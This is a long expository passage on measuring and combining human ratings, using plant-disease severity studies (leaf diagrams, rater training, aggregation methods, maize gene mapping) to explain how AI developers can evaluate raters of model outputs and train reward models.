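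The experiment had no group that rated 100 leaves without feedback, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement. Practice probably doesn't explain most of it, because raters who don't see the correct answers can't learn that a leaf they rated 33 should be a 10. A bigger weakness is that Newton and Hackett measured the improvement while people were still getting feedback and didn't test whether it lasted.

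Nutter and Schultz also found in 1995 that computer training improved accuracy, but in an earlier test by Parker and Royle, training with DISTRAIN failed to make two novices accurate. Parker and colleagues reported in 1995 that the benefits of training may be short-lived. R4PDE's *Training sessions*, a chapter in an online textbook of plant disease epidemiology, recommends regular retraining for this reason and says researchers still need to find out how often.

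Current programs use the same method. *TraineR* (Del Ponte, 2023) describes an app that draws an oval leaf with lesions of any chosen number, size and colour. At the end of a session, the app lists the user's estimates beside the actual values and reports Lin's coefficient. A later version, TraineR2, uses photographs of real symptoms. Crop Protection Network's *Severity Estimation Training* offers quizzes with immediate feedback on maize and soybean diseases.

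An AI developer can do the same with reference items, but should use separate items for teaching and testing, since raters may otherwise remember the answers. After training, the developer can mix unannounced test items into ordinary work and compare accuracy in the first week with accuracy a month later. One retest is not enough, because *The reliability of visual estimates of disease severity on cereal leaves* found that estimates can change considerably over short periods. The results would show how fast the raters' skill fades, which is a better basis for scheduling retraining than another project's schedule.

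### Speed

Parker and Royle also studied how fast observers work. *Sampling and monitoring disease in winter wheat*, a summary of their three-year project from AHDB, Britain's farming levy board, reports that people assessing model leaves may have become less precise and less consistent as they worked faster. It suggests that assessing large numbers of plants could make observers worse at the task.

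The barley trial suggests the opposite. The experienced assessor and the beginner who agreed with them were much faster than the other two, and at least as accurate. But this finding comes from observing only four people, and skill could explain both the speed and the accuracy of the faster pair. A skilled rater may naturally work fast and still get worse when given a quota, so both findings could be correct.

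Developers can see how long a rater spends on each answer, but accuracy on reference items is a better basis for keeping or dismissing raters. Extreme speed is an exception, because someone who approves a 2,000-word answer in ten seconds has not read it. To find out how a quota affects ratings, a developer could give the same raters a tight time limit on a random half of the items and a generous limit on the other half.

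### How standard area diagrams work

Raters have to remember their training, but they can keep standard area diagrams beside the leaf as they work. To make a set, a researcher collects diseased specimens, measures the disease severity on each, and selects or draws examples at increasing levels. In the review by Del Ponte and colleagues, the median study used 100 specimens. The sets had between 3 and 13 diagrams, most often six.

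A rater finds the two diagrams that the leaf falls between and estimates a value in that range. If a leaf looks slightly worse than the 10 percent diagram and much better than the 20 percent one, the rater might write 12. Some raters instead copy the number from the closest diagram, which turns the diagrams into a coarse scale.

Researchers test a set of diagrams by having people rate measured specimens first without it and then with it. Of the 105 studies in the review, 78 used the same raters for both rounds. Another 18 had raters work only with the diagrams, so they could show how accurate the aided estimates were but not whether the diagrams had improved them.

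In *Development and validation of standard area diagrams to aid assessment of pecan scab* (Yadav, de Vos and colleagues, 2013), 23 people rated 40 images, first without diagrams and then with them. In *Standard Area Diagrams for Pecan Leaf Scab* (Hilton, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 36 people did the same with 80 images of leaflets. González Domínguez, Martins and colleagues (2014) tested ten experienced and ten inexperienced raters on 50 images of loquat scab. The table gives the raters' average agreement with the measured values, as Lin's coefficient.

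| Study | Without diagrams | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, all raters | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Hilton and colleagues, all raters | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| González Domínguez and colleagues, inexperienced raters | 0.82 | 0.95 |

In the pecan fruit study, nearly all of the gain came from reducing bias, with the bias correction Cb rising from 0.86 to 0.97. Lin's coefficient is Cb multiplied by the correlation r, so the figures with and without the diagrams both imply an average r of about 0.92. The diagrams helped raters assign the right number to what they saw but did little to help them rank the fruits.

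The diagrams improved precision more in the loquat study, where the inexperienced raters' r rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The experienced raters did not improve significantly, and with the diagrams, the novices were more accurate than the experienced raters. In the pecan fruit study, experienced raters had an advantage only without the diagrams. These results give a developer reason to test both experts without reference material and novices with it before choosing between them. But the loquat raters only had to judge how much of a fruit was scabbed, and no set of examples will give a novice the medical knowledge to spot a dangerous dose.

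### How many diagrams, and whether to add training

*Assessing disease severity* (Bock, Hotchkiss and Wood, 2016) compared sets of three, five, seven and ten diagrams, using 12 raters and 20 images of pecan scab. Three diagrams reduced the errors of inaccurate raters as much as ten did, as long as raters estimated a percentage. When raters had to choose the closest diagram instead, only the set of ten did about as well as percentage estimates. With so few raters and images, the study could have missed a modest benefit from extra diagrams. Del Ponte and colleagues recommend six to ten diagrams, no more than 15 percentage points apart, with about two extra below 10 percent, where people tend to overestimate.

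Cazon, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing visual estimation of peanut late leaf spot severity with online training*, compared diagrams with TraineR2 training. Training raised Lin's coefficient from 0.82 to 0.91, and diagrams raised it from 0.89 to 0.96. Using both gave 0.97, statistically similar to diagrams alone.

The higher final score with diagrams doesn't show that diagrams are the better tool, because the unaided ratings started at different levels. Training produced the larger gain, 0.09 against 0.07, though it had more room for improvement. The study's precision figures are also doubtful. It reports an r of 0.73 before training, below the Lin's coefficient of 0.82. That is impossible for any one set of estimates, because Lin's coefficient is r multiplied by Cb, which can't exceed 1. The figures would make sense if they were values of r².

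A developer can make something like standard area diagrams by collecting example answers of known quality and keeping them on the rater's screen. This is fairly easy for factual accuracy, because a specialist can check a correct answer and then write versions with one, two, four and eight errors. Most of the examples should be close in quality to the outputs raters will see, just as pathologists add diagrams at low severity. If nearly all of a model's answers have zero to two errors, an example with eight is of little use.

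The examples also have to match the task. Del Ponte and colleagues counted 127 sets of diagrams for 103 diseases. So many exist because rust on a soybean leaf doesn't look like scab on a pecan. Examples of good programming answers may do little to help someone rate legal advice. Examples should also be realistic. One criticism from Parker and Royle's project was that assessment keys relied on a strong contrast between diseased and healthy areas, which real leaves often lack. Likewise, an example with an absurd error, such as treating a fungus with petrol, would teach raters little about spotting plausible errors.

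### Why the least accurate raters gain most

In both pecan fruit studies that tested diagrams, the least accurate raters improved most, partly because they had more room to improve. A rater with a Lin's coefficient of 0.60 can gain up to 0.40, while a rater at 0.95 can gain only up to 0.05. Diagrams and feedback are also good at correcting bias, and a rater who estimates every severity at two or three times its true value has a large bias to correct.

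The pattern would appear to some extent even if the diagrams did nothing. Suppose 23 raters are equally good, each with a long-run coefficient of 0.80, and their scores on any one test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.08. The five lowest scorers on the first test will average about 0.70. On a second test, without any help, their average will return to about 0.80, an apparent gain of 0.10, while the five highest scorers will appear to lose about as much. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any study that selects the worst raters on one test and retests them.

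Regression to the mean can't explain why a whole group improves, because the apparent gains and losses cancel out. But the order of the tests might. In the usual design, raters use the diagrams only on their second attempt, when they have already practised, often on the same images. The researchers then credit the diagrams with anything the raters learned from practice.

The loquat study suggests that this effect is not large, at least for experienced people. Its experienced raters went through the images in the same order as the novices and didn't improve significantly. But novices may learn more from practice, which could still have inflated their gain somewhat.

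A better design adds a second group that rates the images twice without diagrams. If the group with diagrams gains 0.10 and the other group gains 0.03, the diagrams probably account for about 0.07. The second group also shows how much the lowest scorers improve through regression to the mean alone. Reversing the order for half of the raters wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't forget diagrams they have already studied. Del Ponte and colleagues recommend repeating the ratings after one or two weeks, both without and with the diagrams, to measure the effect of training and experience.

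The published studies may also overstate how much diagrams would help a typical professional. Of the 61 studies in the review that recorded raters' experience, 38 used only inexperienced raters and three used only experienced ones. An AI developer who tests a new guide on students could similarly overestimate how much it will help doctors.

### Agreement can rise faster than accuracy

Yadav and colleagues also found that agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), rose from 0.77 without diagrams to 0.96 with them. Agreement with the measured values rose less, from 0.79 to 0.89, but the two statistics are not directly comparable.

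If two raters' estimates each have a correlation of r with the actual values, and their errors are unrelated, then the correlation between the two raters is r². An r of 0.92 gives 0.85. The ICC should be no higher than this, since differences in strictness only lower it. Without diagrams, the ICC was 0.77, which is within that limit. With diagrams it was 0.96, which unrelated errors could explain only if r were about 0.98.

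The most likely explanation is that raters with the same diagrams began to make the same errors on the same fruits. Perhaps a fruit with many small spots looked closest to a diagram with more disease, and nearly everyone overestimated it. The 0.92 is approximate because it comes from averages over all the raters, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.96 is large. The diagrams did make the raters more accurate, but anyone who saw only the ICC would think that almost all of the error had gone.

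The pathologists could detect this because they had measured the fruits. AI developers often train raters to match a written guideline, a senior colleague's answers or the majority view, and then report that agreement has risen. Suppose three people estimate disease severity on a leaf at 20, 24 and 28 percent when the actual value is 10. If they discuss it and settle on 24, they agree perfectly but are still 14 points too high. Seeing the value measured from a scan of the leaf can help them agree on 10 instead.

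Using an expert as the standard doesn't avoid the problem. Assessor B in the computer experiment, who was the experienced assessor from the barley trial, estimated about 17 percent for a leaf with 10 percent disease before getting feedback. If B also overestimated in the field, training the beginners to match B would have taught them the same bias, and their estimates would have become less accurate as they matched B more closely. Newton and Hackett had no measurements from the field, so they couldn't check whether B overestimated there.

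Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to judge the effect of training on people who rate AI output. In one, six clinicians who rated chatbot conversations about suicide agreed fairly well after training. In the other, three psychiatrists discussed their rubric together but did not agree well. Neither study had its clinicians rate the same material before training, so we can't tell how much the training changed their agreement. Both also lacked an independent standard for the quality of a reply, so we can't tell whether agreement made the ratings more accurate.

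### When the guideline defines the right answer

When a question is one of convention, there is a good argument that agreeing with the guideline is accuracy, because the guideline often defines what the developer wants. Once a researcher has decided whether yellow halos count as disease, a rater who ignores the decision is wrong for that study. If a company decides that its chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI, a rater who approves an answer without the disclosure has made an error, even if the rater thinks the rule is silly.

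But writing something in a guideline doesn't make it true. If a guideline gives the wrong maximum dose for a medicine, raters who follow it perfectly will reward dangerous answers. A guideline also can't show that users are better off when a chatbot follows it. A developer who trains raters on a disclosure rule can say that they apply it consistently, but would need other evidence that the rule helps people in a crisis.

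A guideline usually mixes conventions, facts and predictions, so the developer should label each one. For conventions, the people who wrote the guideline can supply the correct answers to reference items, preferably before they see any raters' scores. For facts, the answers should come from a test, a measurement or a documented source, even when the guideline's writers are confident. For predictions, such as a claim that users will follow blunt advice more often than gentle advice, the answers have to come from a study of what users do.

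Even for conventions, agreement among trained raters doesn't prove that they are following the written guideline. A team that talks every week will develop habits for cases the guideline doesn't cover, and newcomers will pick them up. To check for this, the developer can give the guideline to a few qualified people who have never met the team and have them rate 100 recent items alone. If they agree with the team about as well as its members agree with each other, the guideline probably contains the standard the team uses. If they don't, the developer can look at the items where the groups differ and decide whether to write the team's habit into the guideline or train the team out of it.

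## Assigning items to raters and combining their scores

Training reduces raters' errors but doesn't eliminate them, so researchers often collect several judgements of the same item and combine them. This works well against errors that differ between raters but doesn't reduce errors they share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a rater's score for an item has four parts:

score = q + B + b + e

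Here q is the item's true value, B is the shared bias, b is the rater's own strictness and e is a random error. As before, b is negative for a rater who scores low and positive for one who scores high. It measures the rater's distance from the average of all the raters the researcher might have used, so b averages zero across that population, and any average error that remains is part of B.

Now let k raters score the item. Every score contains q and B, so averaging leaves both as they were. The variance of a sum of k unrelated errors is k times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The average therefore has a variance of (V(b) + V(e)) / k, and its expected squared error is:

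B² + (V(b) + V(e)) / k

If B is 5 points and the two variances add up to 100, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 11.2 points with one rater, 6.7 with five and 5.1 with a hundred. Most of the benefit comes from the first few raters, and the error stays above 5 points however many raters are added.

Shared bias can also vary between items, as it did with the number of spots on grass leaves, so it doesn't always cancel in a comparison.

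### Group averages for pecan scab

Bock and colleagues published each pecan rater's average estimate, so the average for a panel of five is easy to calculate. The table compares these panel averages with the measured severities.

| Actual severity | Image set | Measured average | Five experienced raters | Five novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6% | First | 3.6 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 0 to 6% | Second | 3.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
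| 6 to 25% | First | 13.0 | 18.1 | 17.4 |
| 6 to 25% | Second | 12.9 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| 25 to 75% | First | 46.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| 25 to 75% | Second | 49.3 | 53.4 | 57.7 |

On the moderately diseased fruit in the first set, four of the five experienced raters overestimated, so averaging their scores cancelled little of the error. The raters' individual averages were off by a mean of 6.8 points, and the group average was off by 5.1. In the second set, two raters overestimated and three underestimated. Their individual averages were off by a mean of 2.3 points, and the group average was off by only 0.3.

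A correction learned from the first set would have failed for the group, as well as for rater 12. Subtracting 5.1 points in the second set would have lowered a nearly perfect 12.6 to 7.5.

The 5.1-point overestimate may not be a shared bias. The five experts' averages had a standard deviation of 7.5, so the group average has a standard error of about 3.4. With so few raters, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average of all such experts runs from about 9 to 27, which includes the measured 13.0. Dropping the one rater who averaged 29.7 lowers the group average to 15.2. If experts generally vary this much, it would take about 11 of them to distinguish a 5-point shared bias from chance.

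The evidence for shared bias is stronger on the lightly diseased fruit, where all four group averages were between 1.5 and 2.4 times the measured severity.

### Few raters for comparisons, several for values

Plant pathologists advise using as few raters as possible in an experiment and, if one isn't enough, assigning them at random to the plots or plants. AI projects often use far more raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness.

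Both practices can be right, because they serve different purposes. A fungicide trial measures the difference between sprayed and unsprayed plots. If one person rates every plot, the average difference is:

(q₁ + B + b) − (q₂ + B + b) = q₁ − q₂

Comparing two treatments scored by the same rater cancels the rater's strictness, as in a paired comparison, along with any constant shared bias. A rater who doubles every severity will still double the difference between the treatments, but won't create one where none exists.

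With a second rater, strictness affects the comparison again because b now differs between plots. Random allocation makes the difference equally likely to favour either treatment, but it still adds scatter. It is often better for each rater to score complete blocks, which are groups of plots that contain every treatment. The researcher can then compare treatments scored by the same rater within each block.

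A survey of how much disease a region has doesn't compare treatments, so the surveyor's bias can't be canceled by subtracting one estimate from another. If the surveyor overestimates by 17 points, the survey's result will be 17 points too high. Using several raters reduces that risk, but it doesn't reduce any bias they share.

An AI developer who wants to know which of two models gives better answers should likewise have the same people score both. To estimate what share of a model's answers is dangerous, the developer needs several raters and some reference items. When raters compare pairs of answers to train a reward model, a rater's strictness cancels within each comparison but their tastes do not, so a model trained on one person's choices may learn, for example, that person's preference for long answers. This is a good reason to spread the comparisons over many people, even if only one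 of them judges each pair.

### When the rater and the item are mixed up

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, asked 148 three-person teams to design products by combining everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Some teams could use a language model while they searched for ideas, and others only later, while they selected and developed them. Four experts in innovation or industrial design scored every proposal for creativity without knowing which kind of team had written it. The teams with early access scored 0.36 points higher than those with late access.

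The four experts' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. If the harshest had scored only the early teams and the most lenient only the late ones, the difference in strictness alone would have put the late teams ahead by 2.3 points, more than six times the real effect and in the opposite direction. Every expert scored every submission, which prevented this confounding. Each of the four rated the early teams higher.

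Random allocation would have avoided the false result but made the experiment less precise. Huang, Yu and colleagues estimated a variance of 1.09 between raters, 0.29 between teams and proposals, and 0.63 for everything else. The scores would have a variance of 0.92 if one rater scored every proposal and 2.01 if each proposal had a randomly chosen rater, so random allocation would need 2.2 times as many proposals for the same precision.

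Many projects have too much material for every rater to score all of it. Suppose rater A scores 50 answers and averages 4, while rater B scores 50 others and averages 3. B may be harsher, or may have received worse answers. If the developer assigned the answers at random, B is much more likely to be harsher. But if A is a programmer who scored code and B is a doctor who scored medical advice, the developer needs items that both have scored to tell which explanation is right.

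If random error were the same as in the creativity study, the estimated difference in strictness between two raters would have a standard error of 0.25 of a point with 20 shared items and 0.16 with 50. Two raters who share no items can be compared through a third. If A and C each share 20 items with B, the estimated difference between A and C would have a standard error of 0.35.

A common set that everyone scores avoids such chains. The hate speech collection includes 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, which its creators used as the foundation for their scale. A developer should spread the common items throughout the rating period, because if raters score them all on the first day, the developer can't use them to tell who became harsher later.

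### More items or more raters per item

A developer who can pay for 400 judgements could have 400 answers scored once or 100 answers scored four times. If the goal is to estimate a model's average quality, and the design has taken care of strictness, the variance of that estimate with n items and k raters per item is:

V(q) / n + V(e) / (n × k)

Since n × k is fixed at 400, the second part stays the same however the developer divides the work, but the first part grows as n falls. With the variances from the creativity study, the standard error is 0.048 for 400 items scored once and 0.067 for 100 items scored four times. Scoring more items is more precise because an extra item reduces both the rating error and the risk of picking an unusual set of answers, while an extra rater reduces only the rating error.

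If a decision concerns one particular answer, rating other answers doesn't reduce the error in that answer's score. One rater's random error in that study has a standard deviation of 0.79, and averaging four raters cuts it to 0.40. It therefore makes sense to have several raters judge each item that developers will reuse for years to test models or qualify new raters.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. They used 50,000 labels in each of two training sets, one with ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs of answers and the other with one label for each of 50,000 pairs. On test pairs, a Gemma model trained on the 50,000 pairs matched the majority preference 87 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when trained on the 5,000 pairs.

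The experiment favours more items, but not decisively. The two versions also used different training methods, supervised learning for the ten-label pairs and reinforcement learning for the single-label pairs. When Li and colleagues changed the reward formula, the advantage disappeared on a second model, Qwen. The labels came from a language model imitating people with various personas, so the result might differ with human raters, who get tired and vary in skill. For the test set, Li and colleagues collected ten labels on each of 1,000 pairs.

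Even a project that favours more items over more scores per item should have some items scored twice. If every item has one rater and no rater repeats an item, the data cannot be used to estimate how much of the variation is error.

### Agreement near zero, rankings in common

Developers often check agreement before deciding whether ratings are worth combining, and the result depends a lot on which statistic they use. For the creativity scores, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03, which suggests that the four experts agreed barely more than they would by chance. But the correlations between their scores for the teams ranged from 0.35 to 0.55.

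Differences in strictness between raters lower alpha but don't affect a correlation. In this study, those differences made up more than half of the total variance. If they count as error, the average of the four experts' scores has a reliability of 0.46. If only the ranking of the teams matters, the usual formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of about 0.78, based on the mean correlation of 0.465. The experts agreed moderately on which teams did better, though a correlation of 0.35 is still low.

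*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes a similar contrast among reviewers with 0 to 19 years of experience. Their alpha was 0.44, but a statistic that ignores differences in strictness showed that they agreed strongly about which systems were better. Strictness explains only part of that contrast, because alpha describes individual ratings, while the other statistic described the average of the whole panel, which is always more reliable than one person's ratings.

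Which figure to rely on depends on how the scores will be used. If every rater scored every system and the developer only wants to rank the systems, a low alpha caused by differences in the raters' strictness does no harm. But it is a serious warning if the developer plans to release any model that scores above 5, because a model's release would then depend on which raters the developer hired.

### Means, medians and votes

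The mean is the natural way to combine scores if raters' errors are unrelated and roughly balanced. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that, in a test of simulated hearing consultations, averaging two raters' scores increased the reliability of the overall score from 0.57 to 0.73. Averaging made the scores more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

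A mean is misleading when different items have different raters. In the creativity study, the four experts' estimated strictness was −1.37, −0.24, 0.67 and 0.94. A product scored only by the two harshest would average 1.6 points less than the same product scored by the two most lenient. One very inaccurate rater can also shift the mean a lot, especially in a small panel.

Taking the median limits the effect of one rater whose scores differ from the rest. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated the behaviour of language models over a series of days. One rater's scores on the main scale averaged 2.47, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21, and taking medians offset the difference. The effect was larger among the pecan novices. On moderately diseased fruit in the first set, one novice's estimates averaged 40.4 percent, which raised the group's mean to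 17.4. The median was 11.7, much closer to the measured 13.0.

But using the median assumes that most raters are about right. The experienced raters' median for the same fruit was 18.1, equal to their mean, because the rater in the middle had also overestimated.

A majority vote combines choices as the median combines numbers. If each rater picks the better answer 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three raters will pick it 78 percent of the time, and a majority of five will pick it 84 percent of the time. On misleading items, the same arithmetic means that adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win and look more certain. If a confident tone fools most people, so that each rater picks the better answer only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three will pick it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven will pick it 25 percent of the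 time.

Adding judges helps least when they tend to make the same errors. Huang, Yu and colleagues also had ten language models score the proposals. The models' scores were consistent with each other but showed no difference between early and late access, while the experts' scores differed by 0.59 standard deviations. If the experts were right, the ten models shared an error that averaging couldn't remove. When the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

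### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Voting and simple averaging give careful and careless experts equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability without needing correct answers and weights their judgements accordingly.

The method gives each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. For each possible correct label, the matrix contains the chance that this rater will give each of the available labels. If the matrices were known, finding the likely answer would be simple. Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand. The good rater picks A and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are then:

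(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

So A is the better answer with a probability of 80 percent, although it lost the vote.

The matrices are not known, so the method has to estimate them. It usually starts from the majority answers and counts how often each rater matches them. It uses those counts to calculate new probabilities for the correct answers, then counts again, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

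*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this to AI training. Raters could prefer A, prefer B or call a tie, so each matrix has three rows and three columns. The method infers a label for every pair and drops the pairs it labels as ties. Pairs on which the reliable raters agree then get more weight in training, but a pair that splits them evenly still gets half the maximum weight.

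On a dataset with 227 annotators, the share of pairs labelled as ties rose from 12 percent under simple aggregation to 29 percent. Huang, Zong and colleagues trained a Llama model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. Its win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Removing the pairs that annotators felt least sure about instead gave 45.2 percent, about half of the gain. With a Qwen model, the win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The gains were much larger with a different training method that had been unstable on the original labels.

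Estimates of an individual rater's reliability can be poor. Most of the annotators with very low reliability scores had labelled only a few pairs, so their scores reflect limited data more than poor skill. A second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so Huang, Zong and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute for the annotator's identity, and argued that the positions differed systematically. But if several people's labels appeared in the same position, the score for that position doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

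A more basic weakness is that the method multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the true answer. When raters share an error, weighting them by agreement gives more weight to those who make it.

Suppose five people judge 100 pairs of answers. On 60 pairs, everyone picks the better answer. On the other 40, the same three raters pick the worse answer because it sounds confident, while the other two choose correctly. The three are right 60 percent of the time and the two are right 100 percent of the time, but measuring them against the majority reverses these figures. The method then gives the two careful raters less weight, which confirms the majority's answers, and the estimates stop changing.

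Reference items can prevent this if the developer estimates the raters' reliability from those items alone. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs have known answers, and the same proportion of them are misleading as in the full set. The two careful raters each get all 20 right and the other three each get 12, which gives the careful raters enough weight to outvote the others. If the developer instead adds the known answers to the pool and starts from the majority vote on the rest, the method estimates reliability at 92 percent for the three who were fooled and 68 percent for the careful two. It still chooses the majority's wrong answer on every misleading pair without a known answer.

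### The many-facet Rasch model

Dawid and Skene's method suits labels such as "A" or "B". For scores on an ordered scale, psychologists and examiners often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the answers and the strictness of the raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol give the formula:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer and δ is the difficulty of the criterion. The rater's strictness is α, which in this formula is positive for a harsh rater. The last term, τ(k), is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k.

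Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.5. For a rater of average strictness (α = 0), the right side is 0.5. The odds of a 4 over a 3 are then 1.65, so a rater choosing between those two scores has a 62 percent chance of giving a 4. For a harsh rater (α = 1), the right side is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38 percent. A 3 from the harsh rater may therefore be as good a sign of quality as a 4 from the average one.

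Raising or lowering all of a rater's scores by a fixed amount to offset their estimated strictness does roughly the same thing. After that adjustment, a 4 from the harshest expert in the creativity study becomes 5.4 and a 5 from the most lenient becomes 4.1. The Rasch model works with odds because scales have ends, and a lenient rater can't add a full point to an answer that already has the top score. Both methods require that raters score some of the same items or receive items at random. Otherwise, their strictness can't be separated from the quality of what they scored.

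*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the model to combine veterinary experts' judgements. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how much harm a claim could do if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. Each of the 4,068 claims had three raters, at least one of them a practising vet. Alpha was only 0.47, but the model showed that most raters used the steps of the scale in a consistent order and placed them at different levels. Kartáč and colleagues therefore calculated the score that a rater with the panel's average steps would have given each claim.

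That adjustment makes the experts' scores comparable, but it can't show which experts judge danger correctly. If the whole panel underestimates the harm from a certain drug, the imaginary average rater will too. In the formula, a bias that all raters share about an answer becomes part of θ.

The standard model also assumes that each rater has one level of strictness. In Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists, Rater C gave lower scores than the other raters for empathy and boundaries but higher scores for safety. A single α for Rater C would average these opposite tendencies and correct none of the scores properly.

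Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, also point out that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent. It ignores changes over time, such as fatigue, and the effect of whatever the rater has just seen, since a mediocre answer may look better after a terrible one. Their extended model adds terms for these effects, but it needs more data as a result. They warn that a panel of about five raters is too small to support conclusions about raters in general.

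A rating scale can be faulty even when raters agree, and the estimated thresholds between its answers can reveal the fault. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments, and on a question about violence the models' alpha was 0.76, which looks respectable. Yet the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer was sometimes easier to reach than the one below it, and the middle answers weren't working as intended. Merging some of those answers, as the collection's creators had already done for human raters, may be a better remedy than adding more raters.

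### Keeping the distribution of judgements

All these methods produce a single answer or score. When informed people legitimately disagree, a developer may prefer to keep the spread of judgements, for example by recording that 70 percent of raters preferred answer A. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict such percentages.

Surprisingly, they could do this with only one label per pair. Let y be 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's prediction. The reward they used is:

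reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If 70 percent of people prefer A, a model that always predicts 1 scores an average of 0.70. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.75, and one that always predicts 0.7 scores 0.79, the highest possible average. Over thousands of similar pairs, the model therefore scores best by learning to predict 0.7, even though no single label contains that number.

This approach assumes that the raters represent the people whose views matter. If a developer hires ten young programmers, their 70 percent estimates the share among young programmers. Small panels are also imprecise. When the true share is 70 percent, a sample of ten raters has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With three raters, the only possible results are 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent.

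A distribution of scores preserves raters' mistakes as well as their opinions, so it suits the contested parts of a rubric better than the parts with a correct answer. Someone must also decide how to handle an even split, because the chatbot can give the user only one reply.

A developer who keeps the original judgements can later change how to combine them. The developer should store each judgement with an anonymous code for the rater, the date and its place in the order of work. Analysts can then calculate medians, adjust scores for strictness or look for drift, none of which is possible if the developer has kept only the average.

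## What rater error does to conclusions and trained models

People collect ratings to decide something, such as which gene to breed for or how a chatbot should answer. Only some rating errors change that decision. Researchers can find out which ones do by repeating the whole analysis for each rater, as two scientists at Cornell University did with maize.

### Twenty-two raters and the same maize genes

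For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2011), Poland and Nelson studied northern leaf blight, a fungal disease that leaves large dead patches on maize leaves. They planted 191 maize lines descended from the same two parents, each with its own fixed mixture of the parents' genes. Over two summers, 22 volunteers rated the plots. Some estimated the percentage of leaf area that was diseased, some used a 0-to-9 scale with roughly logarithmic classes, and four used both.

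Poland and Nelson then looked for parts of the genome that affect resistance. They had 701 markers, which are places where the parents' DNA differs. If lines with one parent's version of a marker have much less disease than lines with the other's, a resistance gene probably lies nearby. They ran this search separately on each rater's scores.

Every rater's scores revealed the regions with large effects, but only some raters' scores revealed those with small effects. Even when every rater's scores revealed a region, the estimates of how much it reduced disease sometimes differed threefold between raters. A second statistical method located the regions more consistently, and its results were nearly the same for both scales.

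A simple model explains all of these results. Suppose a rater's score for a line is:

score = a + c × severity + e

Here a is a constant bias, c is how much the rater stretches differences between lines, and e is a random error. A gene's estimated effect is the difference in average score between lines with one version of the gene and lines with the other. The constant a cancels, as it does in any comparison by one rater, but a rater who doubles every difference also doubles the estimated effect.

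The table shows three imaginary raters who score 191 lines whose actual severities have a standard deviation of 10 points. One gene changes severity by 8 points and another by 5. For each gene, half of the lines have one version and half have the other.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SD of random error | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| SD of scores | 10 | 20 | 25 |
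| Estimated effect of large gene | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Estimated effect of small gene | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Large gene's effect divided by SD of scores | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Small gene's effect divided by SD of scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Poland and Nelson accepted a marker only if its P value was below 0.001. With 191 lines, that requires an effect of roughly 0.48 standard deviations. All three imaginary raters would therefore find the large gene, but rater 3 would miss the small one because of random errors. Rater 2 would find both genes, so stretching alone doesn't hide either of them.

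Standardising, or dividing by the standard deviation of each rater's scores, makes raters 1 and 2 agree exactly. It doesn't fully correct rater 3, because random error also widens the spread of the scores. When Poland and Nelson standardised the real raters' effects, the differences shrank but remained significant.

Standardising also can't show which rater's original estimate was right. Nobody measured the actual disease severity in the maize plots, so the study can assess the raters' precision and consistency but not their accuracy. A breeder who wants to know how many percentage points of leaf area a gene protects would still need to measure leaves. A developer has the same problem when a rater scores a new language model 0.4 points higher than the old one, because another rater might put the same improvement at 1.2 points.

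The plants had finished growing by the first visit, so the diseased share of a plot should not have fallen by the second, which provided one check on the raters. Some raters gave a lower score on the second visit to fewer than 1 percent of the lines, but others did so for more than half. Answers with deliberately added errors can provide a similar check on people who rate AI answers.

Precision also depended on the scale and on experience with this disease. The correlation between a rater's scores for two plots of the same line averaged 0.76 when raters estimated percentages and 0.60 when they used the 0 to 9 scale. Four people used both scales. Depending on the rater, 36 to 97 percent of the percentage estimates fell outside the range of the class that the rater had chosen for the same plot.

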